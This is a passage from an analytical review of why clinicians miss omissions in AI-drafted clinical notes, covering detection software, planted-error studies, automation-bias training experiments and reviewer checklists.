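Low precision may be part of the reason. Reviewers saw about 25 omission flags per document, and only 17.7% of the flags matched a labelled omission. Only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights matched one, so some of the apparent false alarms may reflect disagreement with GPT-5 about what was important. One clinician commented that they relied less on the flags because they rewrote most of the summaries from scratch. The trial did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, and no clinician scored the final summaries, so it can't show which explanation is right. The trial found no benefit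 on the outcome that matters to a patient who needs a repeat scan, which is whether the recommendation reaches the family doctor.

### Learning importance from old summaries

If judging importance is the hard part, software could learn to do it from the summaries clinicians have already written. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used records from 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician-written summary of the stay. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million source sentences by whether its content appeared in that summary. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences in a new chart a clinician would include.

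For a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks the chart's sentences by predicted importance and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of these, and the software presents the uncovered ones as possible omissions. Because the language model checks only 100 sentences, a longer chart adds little to the cost. A check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

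Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which software had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates (56.4%) as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). When the researchers instead had a general language model score the importance of every sentence, much as CARE does, at least one clinician confirmed 33.2% of its candidates and both confirmed 6.8%. Past summaries therefore seem to be a better guide to importance than a language model's ratings, at least in the one hospital that supplied the data.

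Ten candidates are much easier to review than 236 sentences, and in 24 of the 25 summaries at least one of the ten was an omission that both clinicians confirmed. But Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many of the real omissions OmitEHR found, only how many of its candidates were real, because clinicians would have had to read every chart in full. The limit of 100 sentences must exclude some real omissions. In the test records, the clinician's summary reflected the content of about 220 sentences from an average admission, and the top 100 included only 52% of them. Many of those sentences repeat one another, so the share of *facts* that the software never checks is probably smaller.

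The 56.4% may also be too high. Each candidate came with a language model's short explanation of how the sentence fitted into the patient's stay. The explanations avoided saying whether the summary should include the fact, but they may still have made it seem important. The reviewers also saw no unimportant sentences as controls, so nobody knows how often they would have confirmed such sentences. Only half of the candidates that one clinician confirmed were also confirmed by the other.

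A model trained on past summaries also tends to learn their faults. HSSIB found that discharge information often lacks necessary follow-up, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. If a hospital's doctors have regularly left out recommendations for repeat scans, OmitEHR could learn to rank such recommendations low and never check whether the draft includes them. The hospital could guard against this by adding a few closed checks that always run, such as one that confirms the summary includes every follow-up test recommended in a scan report.

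## Whether reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements

Reviewers' *catch rate* is the share of errors they mark or correct. If reviewers miss omissions because there is nothing in the text to check, their catch rate should be lower for omissions than for false statements. If they miss omissions mainly because they check too little, the two rates should be close, at least when the false statements look plausible. The studies that allow a comparison show no clear difference, but each is small or tests omissions that are unusually easy to find.

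### Doctors checking replies to patients

The most direct evidence comes from a *planted-error study*, in which researchers put known errors into drafts to see whether reviewers catch them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, reports that the doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four, and only one doctor fixed them all. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

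Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. They conclude that people miss omissions "but not selectively", unlike LLM judges, though they call the comparison between error types only indicative.

Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes the number of omissions among the four errors. Their numbers are consistent with each other. If all 20 doctors reviewed all four erroneous drafts, they had 80 chances to catch an error and did so 26 or 27 times. No more than seven doctors caught any one error, so five to seven must have caught each.

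The doctors seem to have let omissions through more because they checked too little than because omissions are especially hard to catch. They also let through most of the false statements, even though those were on the page.

### How little four drafts can establish

If five of the 20 doctors caught a particular omission and seven caught a particular false statement, the observed rates would be 25% and 35%, but with only 20 doctors the true rates could be quite different. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, would run from 11% to 47% for the omission and from 18% to 57% for the false statement. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 18 points higher for the omission to 36 points higher for the false statement.

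Combining the drafts helps only a little. If two of the four errors were omissions, the doctors had 40 chances to catch each kind. If their true catch rate for false statements is one third, their rate for omissions would have to be about 9% or lower for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would probably have missed a true omission rate of 20%, which would still be a serious weakness.

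The result also depends on which errors the researchers chose, so recruiting more doctors wouldn't solve the problem. A reply that leaves out a poor kidney result may be much harder to catch than one that doesn't tell the patient when to come back. If the catch rates for individual errors of each kind had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a comparison of two omissions with two false statements could be wrong by 39 points in either direction, even with thousands of doctors. The doctors in this study found all four errors about equally hard to catch, which suggests that the real variation may be smaller, but four errors are too few to measure it.

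### Radiologists proofreading reports

Radiology has larger studies. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reports from a Chinese hospital. Twelve radiologists each proofread 100 reports, half of which contained errors. Fox and colleagues cite the catch rates for omissions, which ranged from 42% to 92%. The original article also gives each radiologist's results for *insertions*, which are wrong words added to the text or put in place of the right ones. Together, the 12 radiologists caught 89 of 144 omissions (61.8%) and 60 of 96 insertions (62.5%).

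These totals come from only 12 different omissions and eight different insertions, and Shen and colleagues warn that their comparisons by error type are probably underpowered. The article also gives two figures for one resident, who caught five of the 12 omissions (42%) according to the table but 25% according to the text. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall detection rate for omissions to about 60%.

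*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used errors that radiologists had made in routine work. Two junior and two senior radiologists read 200 reports, half of them error-free. The table shows how many of the 32 omissions and 19 additions (the nearest equivalent of insertions) they caught.

| Radiologist | Omissions caught | Additions caught |
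|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 56% | 89% |
| Junior 2 | 88% | 79% |
| Senior 1 | 81% | 53% |
| Senior 2 | 66% | 89% |
| All four combined | 73% | 78% |

Two of the radiologists did worse on omissions and two did worse on additions. These individual gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, so reviewers may differ in which kind of error they tend to miss. An average gap close to zero could then hide some reviewers who overlook many omissions. Zhou and colleagues also tested two non-doctors, who caught 19% of the omissions and 32% of the additions. Someone who doesn't know what a report should contain may find it especially hard to see what is missing, but two readers are very weak evidence for this.

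These results don't transfer easily to a discharge summary, because a radiologist can find an omission by comparing two parts of the same report. A radiology report usually has a description of the findings followed by a short conclusion. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the findings include thickened sinus linings, but the conclusion is "Normal study". Shen and colleagues also count "fracture" in place of "no fracture" as an omission because a word is missing, although anyone relying on the report would read a false statement.

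*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* explicitly limits omissions to findings that appear in one part of the report but not in the other, which excludes findings absent from the whole report. Zhou and colleagues similarly excluded reports if someone would have had to look at the images again to confirm the error. Most of the errors they included were known because somebody had already corrected the report, so the test probably lacks the hardest omissions, the ones nobody noticed.

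The proofreading studies are reasonable evidence about one kind of AI draft, the conclusion that software writes from a radiologist's dictated findings. Because those findings are so short, even the view that an omission gives the reader nothing to check predicts that reviewers will miss omissions only slightly more often than false statements. The results are therefore only weak evidence against that view.

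### Two comparisons that don't work

Fox and colleagues also cite doctors' results on a test whose only errors are false statements. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) collected clinical texts that were either correct or contained one wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or cause of infection. Two doctors judged whether 569 of these texts contained an error, and they were right 80% and 72% of the time.

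The 80% is not directly comparable to the 62% for omissions in emergency radiology, because it is an accuracy, which also counts the correct texts that the doctor left alone. If half the texts contain an error, a doctor could reach 80% by catching 60% of the errors with no false alarms, or by catching every error and wrongly flagging 40% of the correct texts. The doctor who scored 80% dropped to 66% when the test also required identifying the sentence containing the error. In about one text in seven, that doctor correctly detected an error but chose the wrong sentence.

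The task also differed in that the doctors had no source to compare with the text. They had to notice errors from medical knowledge or from the rest of the text. In one example, a patient receives methotrexate when the right drug is prednisone. A similar test for omissions would be hard to construct, because a reader can't infer from medical knowledge that a particular patient's scan report recommended another scan.

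Bedi and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, since their clinicians had the source and looked for both kinds of error in the same summaries. Without software flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. But these figures measure different actions. A clinician who rewrites a summary in her own words may delete a hallucination without realising it was false. That probably happened, because in the group with flags, clinicians changed hallucinated sentences about as often when the software had not flagged them (58%) as when it had (51%). The clinicians were also told to look for missing content, which may have raised the figure for omissions.

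### More omissions in the record

People who say that reviewers miss more omissions may mean either of two things. They may mean that a reviewer is less likely to catch an omission than a false statement. Or they may mean that more omissions than false statements end up in the signed record, which could happen even if reviewers caught both equally often. The number of errors that reach the record is

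errors in the drafts × (1 − catch rate)

so a kind of error can dominate the record simply because the drafts contain more of it.

Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in the 450 notes they checked. If reviewers caught a third of each, 191 omissions and 56 hallucinations would remain. If they still caught a third of the hallucinations, they would have to catch 80% of the omissions for equal numbers to remain. With drafts like these, omissions will outnumber hallucinations in the record almost regardless of how reviewers read.

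Other drafts could produce a different result. In their census of three newer scribes, Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 87 of the 565 notes and only errors of other kinds in another 90, though their strict standard probably missed some omissions. With counts this close, the mix of errors left in the record would depend much more on how well reviewers catch each kind.

In the largest set of reports that Zhou and colleagues collected, radiologists working without AI left 552 omissions and 183 additions. They may have made three times as many omissions as additions, or they may have made similar numbers of both and caught more of the additions when they read the reports through. An audit of finished records can't show which explanation is correct, because it doesn't show what the reports contained before that last reading.

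If reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements, it makes sense for a hospital to change how they read drafts. If they catch both kinds of error equally often but the drafts leave out too much, switching to a better AI scribe may help more.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would use the same facts for both kinds of error. Researchers could take a complete and correct discharge summary and make two versions, one that omits the recommendation to repeat the lung scan and one that says no repeat scan is necessary. Either version could lead the family doctor not to order the scan. One group of doctors would review the first version and another group the second, and the groups would swap error types for the next fact. Each doctor would then see both kinds of error but never the same fact twice, and differences in the facts' importance would cancel out.

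These versions are hard to make because notes often repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in their corrected notes, 32% of those present appeared in more than one place. If the researchers change the scan recommendation in the follow-up list but not in the imaging paragraph, the draft contradicts itself, which may help a reviewer catch the false statement. If they delete it only from the list, the remaining mention may make the reviewer think nothing is missing. They should therefore change or remove every mention and test partial omissions separately. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch these.

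Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the study should also rate how serious each error is. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating radiology reports, planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant. But the four radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the hallucinations they found to be insignificant. A doctor who leaves a harmless addition in a draft may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter. The same radiologists logged far more hallucinations than omissions (57% of all errors against 9%), but we can't work out catch rates from these shares without knowing how many errors of each kind were planted.

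The experiment should also vary how well the doctors know the source. One group could review the draft with the chart available but unread, and another could read the relevant documents immediately beforehand. The software should record which documents each doctor opens. It should also record needless additions to the draft, because a reviewer who pastes in large parts of the chart will appear to catch most omissions. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians without flags highlighted an average of 33 source sentences per review, most of which were not labelled omissions.

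A study that tests this should ask reviewers for an ordinary review, and errors should be rare, because people search harder when errors are as common as they were in the proofreading and portal studies. Half the reports in each proofreading study contained errors, as did four of the 18 replies in the portal study.

All this requires a large study. To compare two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of planted errors of each kind is about

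*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 40% and 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 of each. In the portal study, reviewers had 80 chances to catch an error of any kind.

The formula treats every result as independent, but a careful doctor will tend to do well on all her drafts. The usual correction multiplies *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

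where *m* is the number of errors of one kind that each doctor sees and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same doctor. If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the study needs about 730 errors of each kind. This may be too pessimistic if each doctor sees both kinds, because her general carefulness then affects both rates. It wouldn't remove differences like those among Zhou and colleagues' radiologists, some of whom did better on omissions and others on additions. Recruiting more doctors is the best way to average those out.

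If one draft in 20 contained an error, 73 doctors would each have to review 400 drafts to encounter a combined 730 omissions and 730 false statements. At two minutes per draft, that would take each doctor over 13 hours. Researchers could halve the work by putting an error in one draft in ten, but this might make the doctors more alert than usual.

The results from the two groups would also help explain any difference. If doctors who have just read the chart catch omissions and false statements equally often, but those given a chart they haven't read catch far fewer omissions, the main obstacle would be that reviewers don't know what is missing, and the remedy would have to get them to look at the source. If doctors still catch fewer omissions right after reading the chart, they know the fact but don't notice that it is missing or don't judge that it matters. If the two rates are equally low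 among doctors with an unread chart, and the software shows that most never opened it, the better explanation would be that they checked too little.

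## Whether training helps reviewers find omissions

No published trial seems to have trained clinicians to review AI drafts and then counted the omissions they missed. The closest example is probably the pilot exercise for second-year medical students described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. But the exercise was about reaching a diagnosis, which a student could do well without comparing a draft with its source.

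The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from students running simulators and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Warnings about over-reliance have shown no clear effect on how often people miss problems that the automation doesn't flag. Practice with automation that fails silently has done better, though only in one very small experiment. General courses on AI may help, but the best-known trial of doctors who had taken one wasn't designed to test whether the course helped.

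### Warnings and instructions

The flight-task experiment that compared pairs of students with students working alone also compared three kinds of instruction. Skitka told some of the 144 students that they could check the automated aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. The rest also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, which can lead them to follow wrong advice and miss events that the aid doesn't announce. Skitka taught this group ways to avoid both errors, such as watching the instruments when the aid was silent.

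The aid gave wrong advice six times. Students who were told they could check the aid followed the wrong advice 3.84 times on average, those who were told they must check followed it 3.31 times, and those who learned about the errors followed it 2.59 times. Skitka reports that the last group did significantly better than both others, but given the spread of scores, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 looks small enough to be due to chance.

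The aid also failed to announce six events, and the students missed an average of 1.85 of them. The type of instruction made no significant difference to how many they missed. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also concludes that training reduced the first kind of error but not missed events. The abstract of another paper on this research says that training did reduce students' misses of unflagged events, which contradicts both the full report and the 2000 article.

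The experiment could easily have overlooked a useful effect. It had 96 crews, counting each pair as one, so each kind of instruction went to about 32. The number of misses had a standard deviation of 1.81. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, that difference would have to be about

2.8 × 1.81 × √(2/32) ≈ 1.3 misses

Since the average was only 1.85, the teaching would have had to prevent about two-thirds of the misses for the effect to be detected. Participants followed wrong advice about a third less often with the teaching than with the weakest instruction, and a similar reduction in unflagged misses would probably have gone undetected.

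*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Training can still help without preventing the bias. Teaching the students about both errors reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but they still followed it 43% of the time.

### Why knowing about a bias may not be enough

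A warning is easier to act on if something reminds the person of it at the right moment. A message from the aid to press a button could also remind a student to look at the gauge. Without a message, she had to remember on her own while following a moving target with a joystick.

Reviewers may have the same difficulty. A doctor who has learned that scribes invent follow-up plans can check every plan she reads, but if she has learned that scribes leave things out, she has no particular sentence to check. Any of today's 30 notes might lack something, and it is hard to find what's missing without comparing all of them with the source. This would explain why Skitka's teaching seemed to help only with wrong advice, but the experiment didn't test the explanation.

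Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that people may not need much persuading that automation can be wrong. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka gave them 18 versions of the problem, varying each source's reliability and the distance to the nearest airport, and asked which engine they would turn off. Overall, they did not favor the computer. When one source was more reliable, they mostly followed it.

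The students could therefore weigh the computer's advice sensibly when the contrary evidence was in front of them, but in the flight task they had to look for it first. The imaginary problem was also easier because nobody had to fly a plane at the same time. Still, the result suggests that a lecture on trusting AI less could leave a reviewer with reasonable views about AI but no more likely to open the CT report.

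Reviewers also miss some omissions because they lack clinical knowledge. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at biases have had inconsistent benefits. A reviewer who doesn't know that lung nodules often need a second scan could read the radiologist's recommendation and think it too minor for the discharge summary. She may learn more from an hour of training on follow-up after common scans than from the same time spent on automation bias.

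The people who received the warning that reduced the feature-positive effect were already searching for a solution, but a doctor reading a tidy discharge summary may not think there is a problem to solve.

### Practice with silent failures

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which people practised with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The students could also check the tanks, gas flows and other readings themselves, but each reading appeared only when clicked and disappeared after ten seconds.

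Every student heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the others. These students had to record every fault they found, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute session.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed another and then gave a wrong diagnosis. One student hadn't followed the instructions, so the results cover the other 23.

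| What happened in the test | Warned only | Warned and trained with silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had experienced silent failures also requested more readings when the aid reported no problem, 19.1 a minute compared with 14.4. Reviewers must learn a similar habit of consulting the source even when nothing in the draft suggests they should.

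The difference between the groups disappeared at the second unannounced fault, presumably because the warned group had learned from the first one what the others had already learned in training. A person who misses a fault in a simulator has a good chance of finding out, because the readings drift further and further from normal. The doctor who signs the nodule summary gets no such signal, so she may learn nothing from the first omission she misses. If so, practice could matter more for reviewers than it did for these students.

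Training with silent failures did not help people catch wrong diagnoses, which about three-quarters of both groups followed. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, which they ran with others, where people experienced wrong diagnoses in training instead. Those people then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system more when the aid was silent. They seem to have learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses but not its silence. A course that shows doctors only hallucinations might similarly make them better at checking what the draft contains without changing how they search for omissions.

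This is a lot to conclude from such a small experiment. The percentages for the first fault appear to represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but its true size is very uncertain. The students who experienced failures were also the ones who got feedback on them, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. It also measured the effect straight after training.

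A larger experiment with a similar simulator supports the value of experience, though only for wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned all 88 of their engineering students to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail before (20.4%). Seeing the aid fail once apparently made students less likely to follow wrong advice than the warning alone did.

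The same experiment shows why getting people to look isn't always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Four of these five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw.

That is a problem for courses that teach a search technique, such as the fixed order in which radiology trainees learn to view a chest X-ray. A routine could be very useful to a reviewer who would otherwise never open the scan report. But she could also open every document in order, skim past the recommendation for a repeat scan, and wrongly believe she had checked. A test of such a course would have to count the omissions reviewers found as well as the documents they opened.

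### Why practice needs feedback

Reviewers get plenty of practice in their ordinary work but very little feedback. Suppose a doctor signs 2,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and 40 of them lack something serious, which is close to the rate the UC Davis doctors reported. If she catches half of these and later hears about one in 20 of those she missed, she learns of one mistake a year and thinks she reviewed the other 19 notes correctly.

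The experience may even teach a reviewer to check less. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct recommendation increases people's trust, and they put less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, the effort saved reinforces the habit, and they check even less. A reviewer can stay in this loop even after something has gone wrong, as long as nobody tells her.

The students learned of their mistakes within minutes, because the simulator's alarm stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. A training exercise could give similarly quick feedback by showing the reviewer the missing sentence in its source as soon as she approves the draft. Kahl and colleagues argue that doctors may need easy access to the source to verify AI summaries. They need it at least as much when they learn they have missed something, because a score of seven out of ten doesn't show them where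 to look next time.

Asking reviewers how they checked is a poor way to measure whether training helps them find omissions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A doctor who normally sees a follow-up plan at the end of a summary might just as sincerely remember reading one when it was missing.

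### What the trial of AI-trained physicians can show

Many hospitals will probably try a general course on AI first. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is often relevant to that decision, but it's easy to misread. The 44 physicians in the trial, recruited in Pakistan in 2025, had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

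Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each.

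So 20 hours of training didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice. Whether it helped them is a separate question, and answering it would require physicians who hadn't taken the course:

benefit of training = loss from bad advice without training − loss with training

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented 11 points of harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias, so the missing comparison isn't a fault in the trial. But without it, a hospital can't use the result to decide whether to buy the course.

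Cusacovich and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI-literacy training. This doesn't show that the training helps them find omissions, because a doctor can get more good ideas from a chatbot without getting better at noticing what a draft leaves out.

AI literacy courses may not teach reviewers to recognise omissions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) compares what three kinds of health literacy cover, and the comparison includes recognising hallucinations and algorithmic bias but not omissions. It also reports that no validated instrument measures AI health literacy, and that the best-known test of digital health literacy measures how competent people feel. Someone who finishes a course feeling more confident about AI may therefore have learned very little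 about reviewing.

Help during the review could be an alternative to more hours of teaching. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and a similar set of six cases, three with planted errors. Half saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' judgements. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

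The rating gave them a reason to doubt a particular answer while they were reading it, which a course can't do. However, it depended on other models detecting bad advice. Language models are much worse at detecting omissions in clinical notes, so a green light on an incomplete discharge summary could do harm.

### An exercise with planted omissions

The experiments suggest a training exercise that a hospital could build from its own records. Each reviewer would get, say, 36 practice drafts with their sources. Twelve of the drafts would have a planted omission, 12 would have a planted false statement, and 12 would be unaltered. The reviewer would check them as usual, without knowing which were which.

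Draper and colleagues found that AI scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms the patient reported, so the 12 planted omissions should include these. But training only on the most common omissions could teach reviewers to overlook rarer and more dangerous ones, such as failing to mention a stopped blood thinner or a repeat scan. Some of the omitted facts should be missing from the whole draft, and others only from the section where the next reader would look.

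After each draft, the exercise would show the reviewer any error she had missed, with the relevant part of the source. For an omission, it could also help her work out why she missed it. If she never opened the scan report, she needs to change how she searches. If she read the recommendation but thought it unimportant, she needs to learn what a family doctor does with it. If she knew it mattered but assumed the draft included it, she may need to list the main points before she reads the draft.

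The intact drafts are there because a reviewer can improve her catch rate just by becoming more suspicious. Her sensitivity, the measure of how well she tells incomplete drafts from complete ones, is

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table uses invented results to show two reviewers whose catch rates rise by the same amount.

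| | Omissions caught | False alarms on intact drafts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers before training | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Reviewer A afterwards | 60% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Reviewer B afterwards | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

Only reviewer B has become better at finding omissions. Reviewer A has learned to object more often, which may still be worthwhile if the omissions are dangerous and a false alarm takes only a minute to check.

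The evidence for each part of the exercise varies.

| Part of the exercise | Tested or reasoned | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planted omissions | Tested in a simulator, not with drafts | Students who had experienced silent failures missed fewer of the next ones |
| Immediate feedback against the source | Reasoned | Students in the same experiment got feedback after each session, but nobody tested it separately |
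| Varied error rates | Reasoned | In an earlier simulator study, people caught more failures when reliability varied, but this wasn't a training method |
| Separate scores for omissions and false statements | Reasoned | Practice with one kind of failure didn't carry over to the other |
| Intact drafts | Reasoned | They reveal whether reviewers have only become more suspicious |
| Retest after some months | Reasoned | The simulator experiments tested people soon after training |

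Varying the error rate is probably the hardest part to get right. With errors in 24 of 36 drafts, a reviewer soon learns to expect one, which is good for practice but unlike a normal clinic. Later sessions could have fewer errors. To get near the real rate, the hospital could mix an occasional practice draft into a reviewer's normal work over several months. These drafts should describe invented patients, because a planted omission that the reviewer missed in a real patient's summary could reach the family doctor.

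The retest should use new drafts so that reviewers can't do well by remembering the old ones. If the hospital trained a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first and retested everyone before training the rest, it would also have a randomized trial of the training, which nobody seems to have done.

Individual scores need careful interpretation. A reviewer who catches six of 12 omissions has a catch rate of 50%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Her score can start a useful conversation with her, but 12 omissions are far too few to certify her as safe. Results from 50 reviewers would be much better evidence of whether the exercise works and which omissions almost everyone misses.

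### The case against relying on training

Even an effective course might not work for long. Reichenbach and colleagues found that an early failure of the aid still made students check more two hours later, but their trust in it had partly recovered. Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after six months with a scribe that usually writes good notes. Each time a doctor signs a draft after a quick look and nothing bad happens, the experience works against what she learned. Refresher sessions could help, though a hospital would have to guess how often to hold them.

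Training also takes a lot of clinicians' time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read and absorb the notes in a simulated primary care record. At that rate, reading the sources for 36 practice drafts would take more than four hours. Training on short consultations would be quicker, but it would give reviewers less practice with long, unfamiliar charts.

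If the training works by getting people to read the source, it will take more of their time afterwards than during the course. A doctor who checks 20 summaries a day and spends seven minutes on each record needs two hours and 20 minutes. Even if she knows exactly what to do, she may not have that time in a clinic with ten-minute appointments. Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who has to take over from automation needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, because something unusual has probably gone wrong. Only the hospital can reduce a reviewer's workload, though a course can improve her skill.

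Training may also make it easier to blame the reviewer. Once a hospital can show that she completed a course on omissions, a missing recommendation for a repeat scan looks like her failure, even if the scribe leaves out such recommendations every week. Sánchez describes accountability for AI-supported decisions as shared among the software's developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. A training certificate could shift more of that accountability to users without making the drafts more complete.

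It is also unclear whether holding people more accountable makes them check better. In the experiment with pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

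A hospital can reduce the risk of unfair blame by using the exercise to test its own systems as well as its staff. If 45 of 50 trained reviewers miss the same stopped drug, the hospital could ask the supplier to change how the scribe handles stopped drugs, or add a check for them to the software. Either would probably be a better response than another lecture. The revised prompt described earlier more than halved major omissions without taking any reviewer's time.

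## Checklists and reading procedures for reviewers

A reviewer can use a checklist as she reads, whereas a course on omissions has to influence her work months later. A checklist also replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with checks for specific items. Software does better with these checks than with the open question, and people might too. No trial of a checklist for reviewing AI drafts seems to have been published yet, so the evidence comes from studies of doctors handing over patients and people reading scans.

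### Categories and facts

A hospital could write a single checklist for all patients, covering allergies, medication changes, pending results, abnormal findings, safety advice, and follow-up with a date and a responsible person. Reviewers could use it without preparation. The alternative is to list, from each patient's source material, the facts that patient's draft must contain.

Suppose the discharge summary for the woman with the lung nodule includes an appointment with her family doctor in two weeks but omits the repeat CT she needs in six months. If the checklist item is "Follow-up recorded?", the reviewer sees the appointment and ticks the box. If the item is "Repeat CT in six months recorded?", the appointment doesn't satisfy it, and the reviewer finds the omission.

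The second item works only because somebody has read the scan report. A reviewer who had read the report could write the item herself before opening the draft. A reviewer who hadn't would need a colleague or software to prepare the list, and the list would leave out anything they missed.

A compromise is for a checklist item to name a place in the source instead of a fact. For example, an item could read, "Open each scan report. Is every recommendation in the follow-up list, with a date and a person responsible?" The wording is the same for every patient, but the answer depends on the patient's chart. Because the item names the follow-up list, it should also catch a summary that mentions a recommended repeat scan only under imaging.

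Checklist questions need exact wording, as two drafts from the census by Fox and colleagues suggest. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and prescribed a drug, but the note left out the patient's answer. "Allergies recorded?" would be enough to catch that. In another, the doctor was arranging an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for that day if reception had a free slot, but the note recorded it as done. A reviewer could tick "Tests recorded?" without noticing the error, whereas "Which tests still have to happen?" might prompt her to check.

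*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses clinicians' online discussions. One is about an AI-generated discharge summary that a rehabilitation clinician received from another hospital. The summary listed the drugs the patient had started but didn't explain the unusual combination of painkillers or the anticonvulsant dose. It also left out whether the patient had had a seizure and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The summary would pass the checklist item "New medicines listed?" but fail "Reason and stopping plan for each new medicine?" A single forum post can't show how common such gaps are.

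Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a summary can be factually supported and still leave out a decision, qualification, quantity or condition that is essential to the source's meaning. Reviewers could therefore tick a checklist item only when the summary includes these essential details. If the source advises a repeat scan in six months, "Repeat scan advised" shouldn't count.

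### Evidence from handovers

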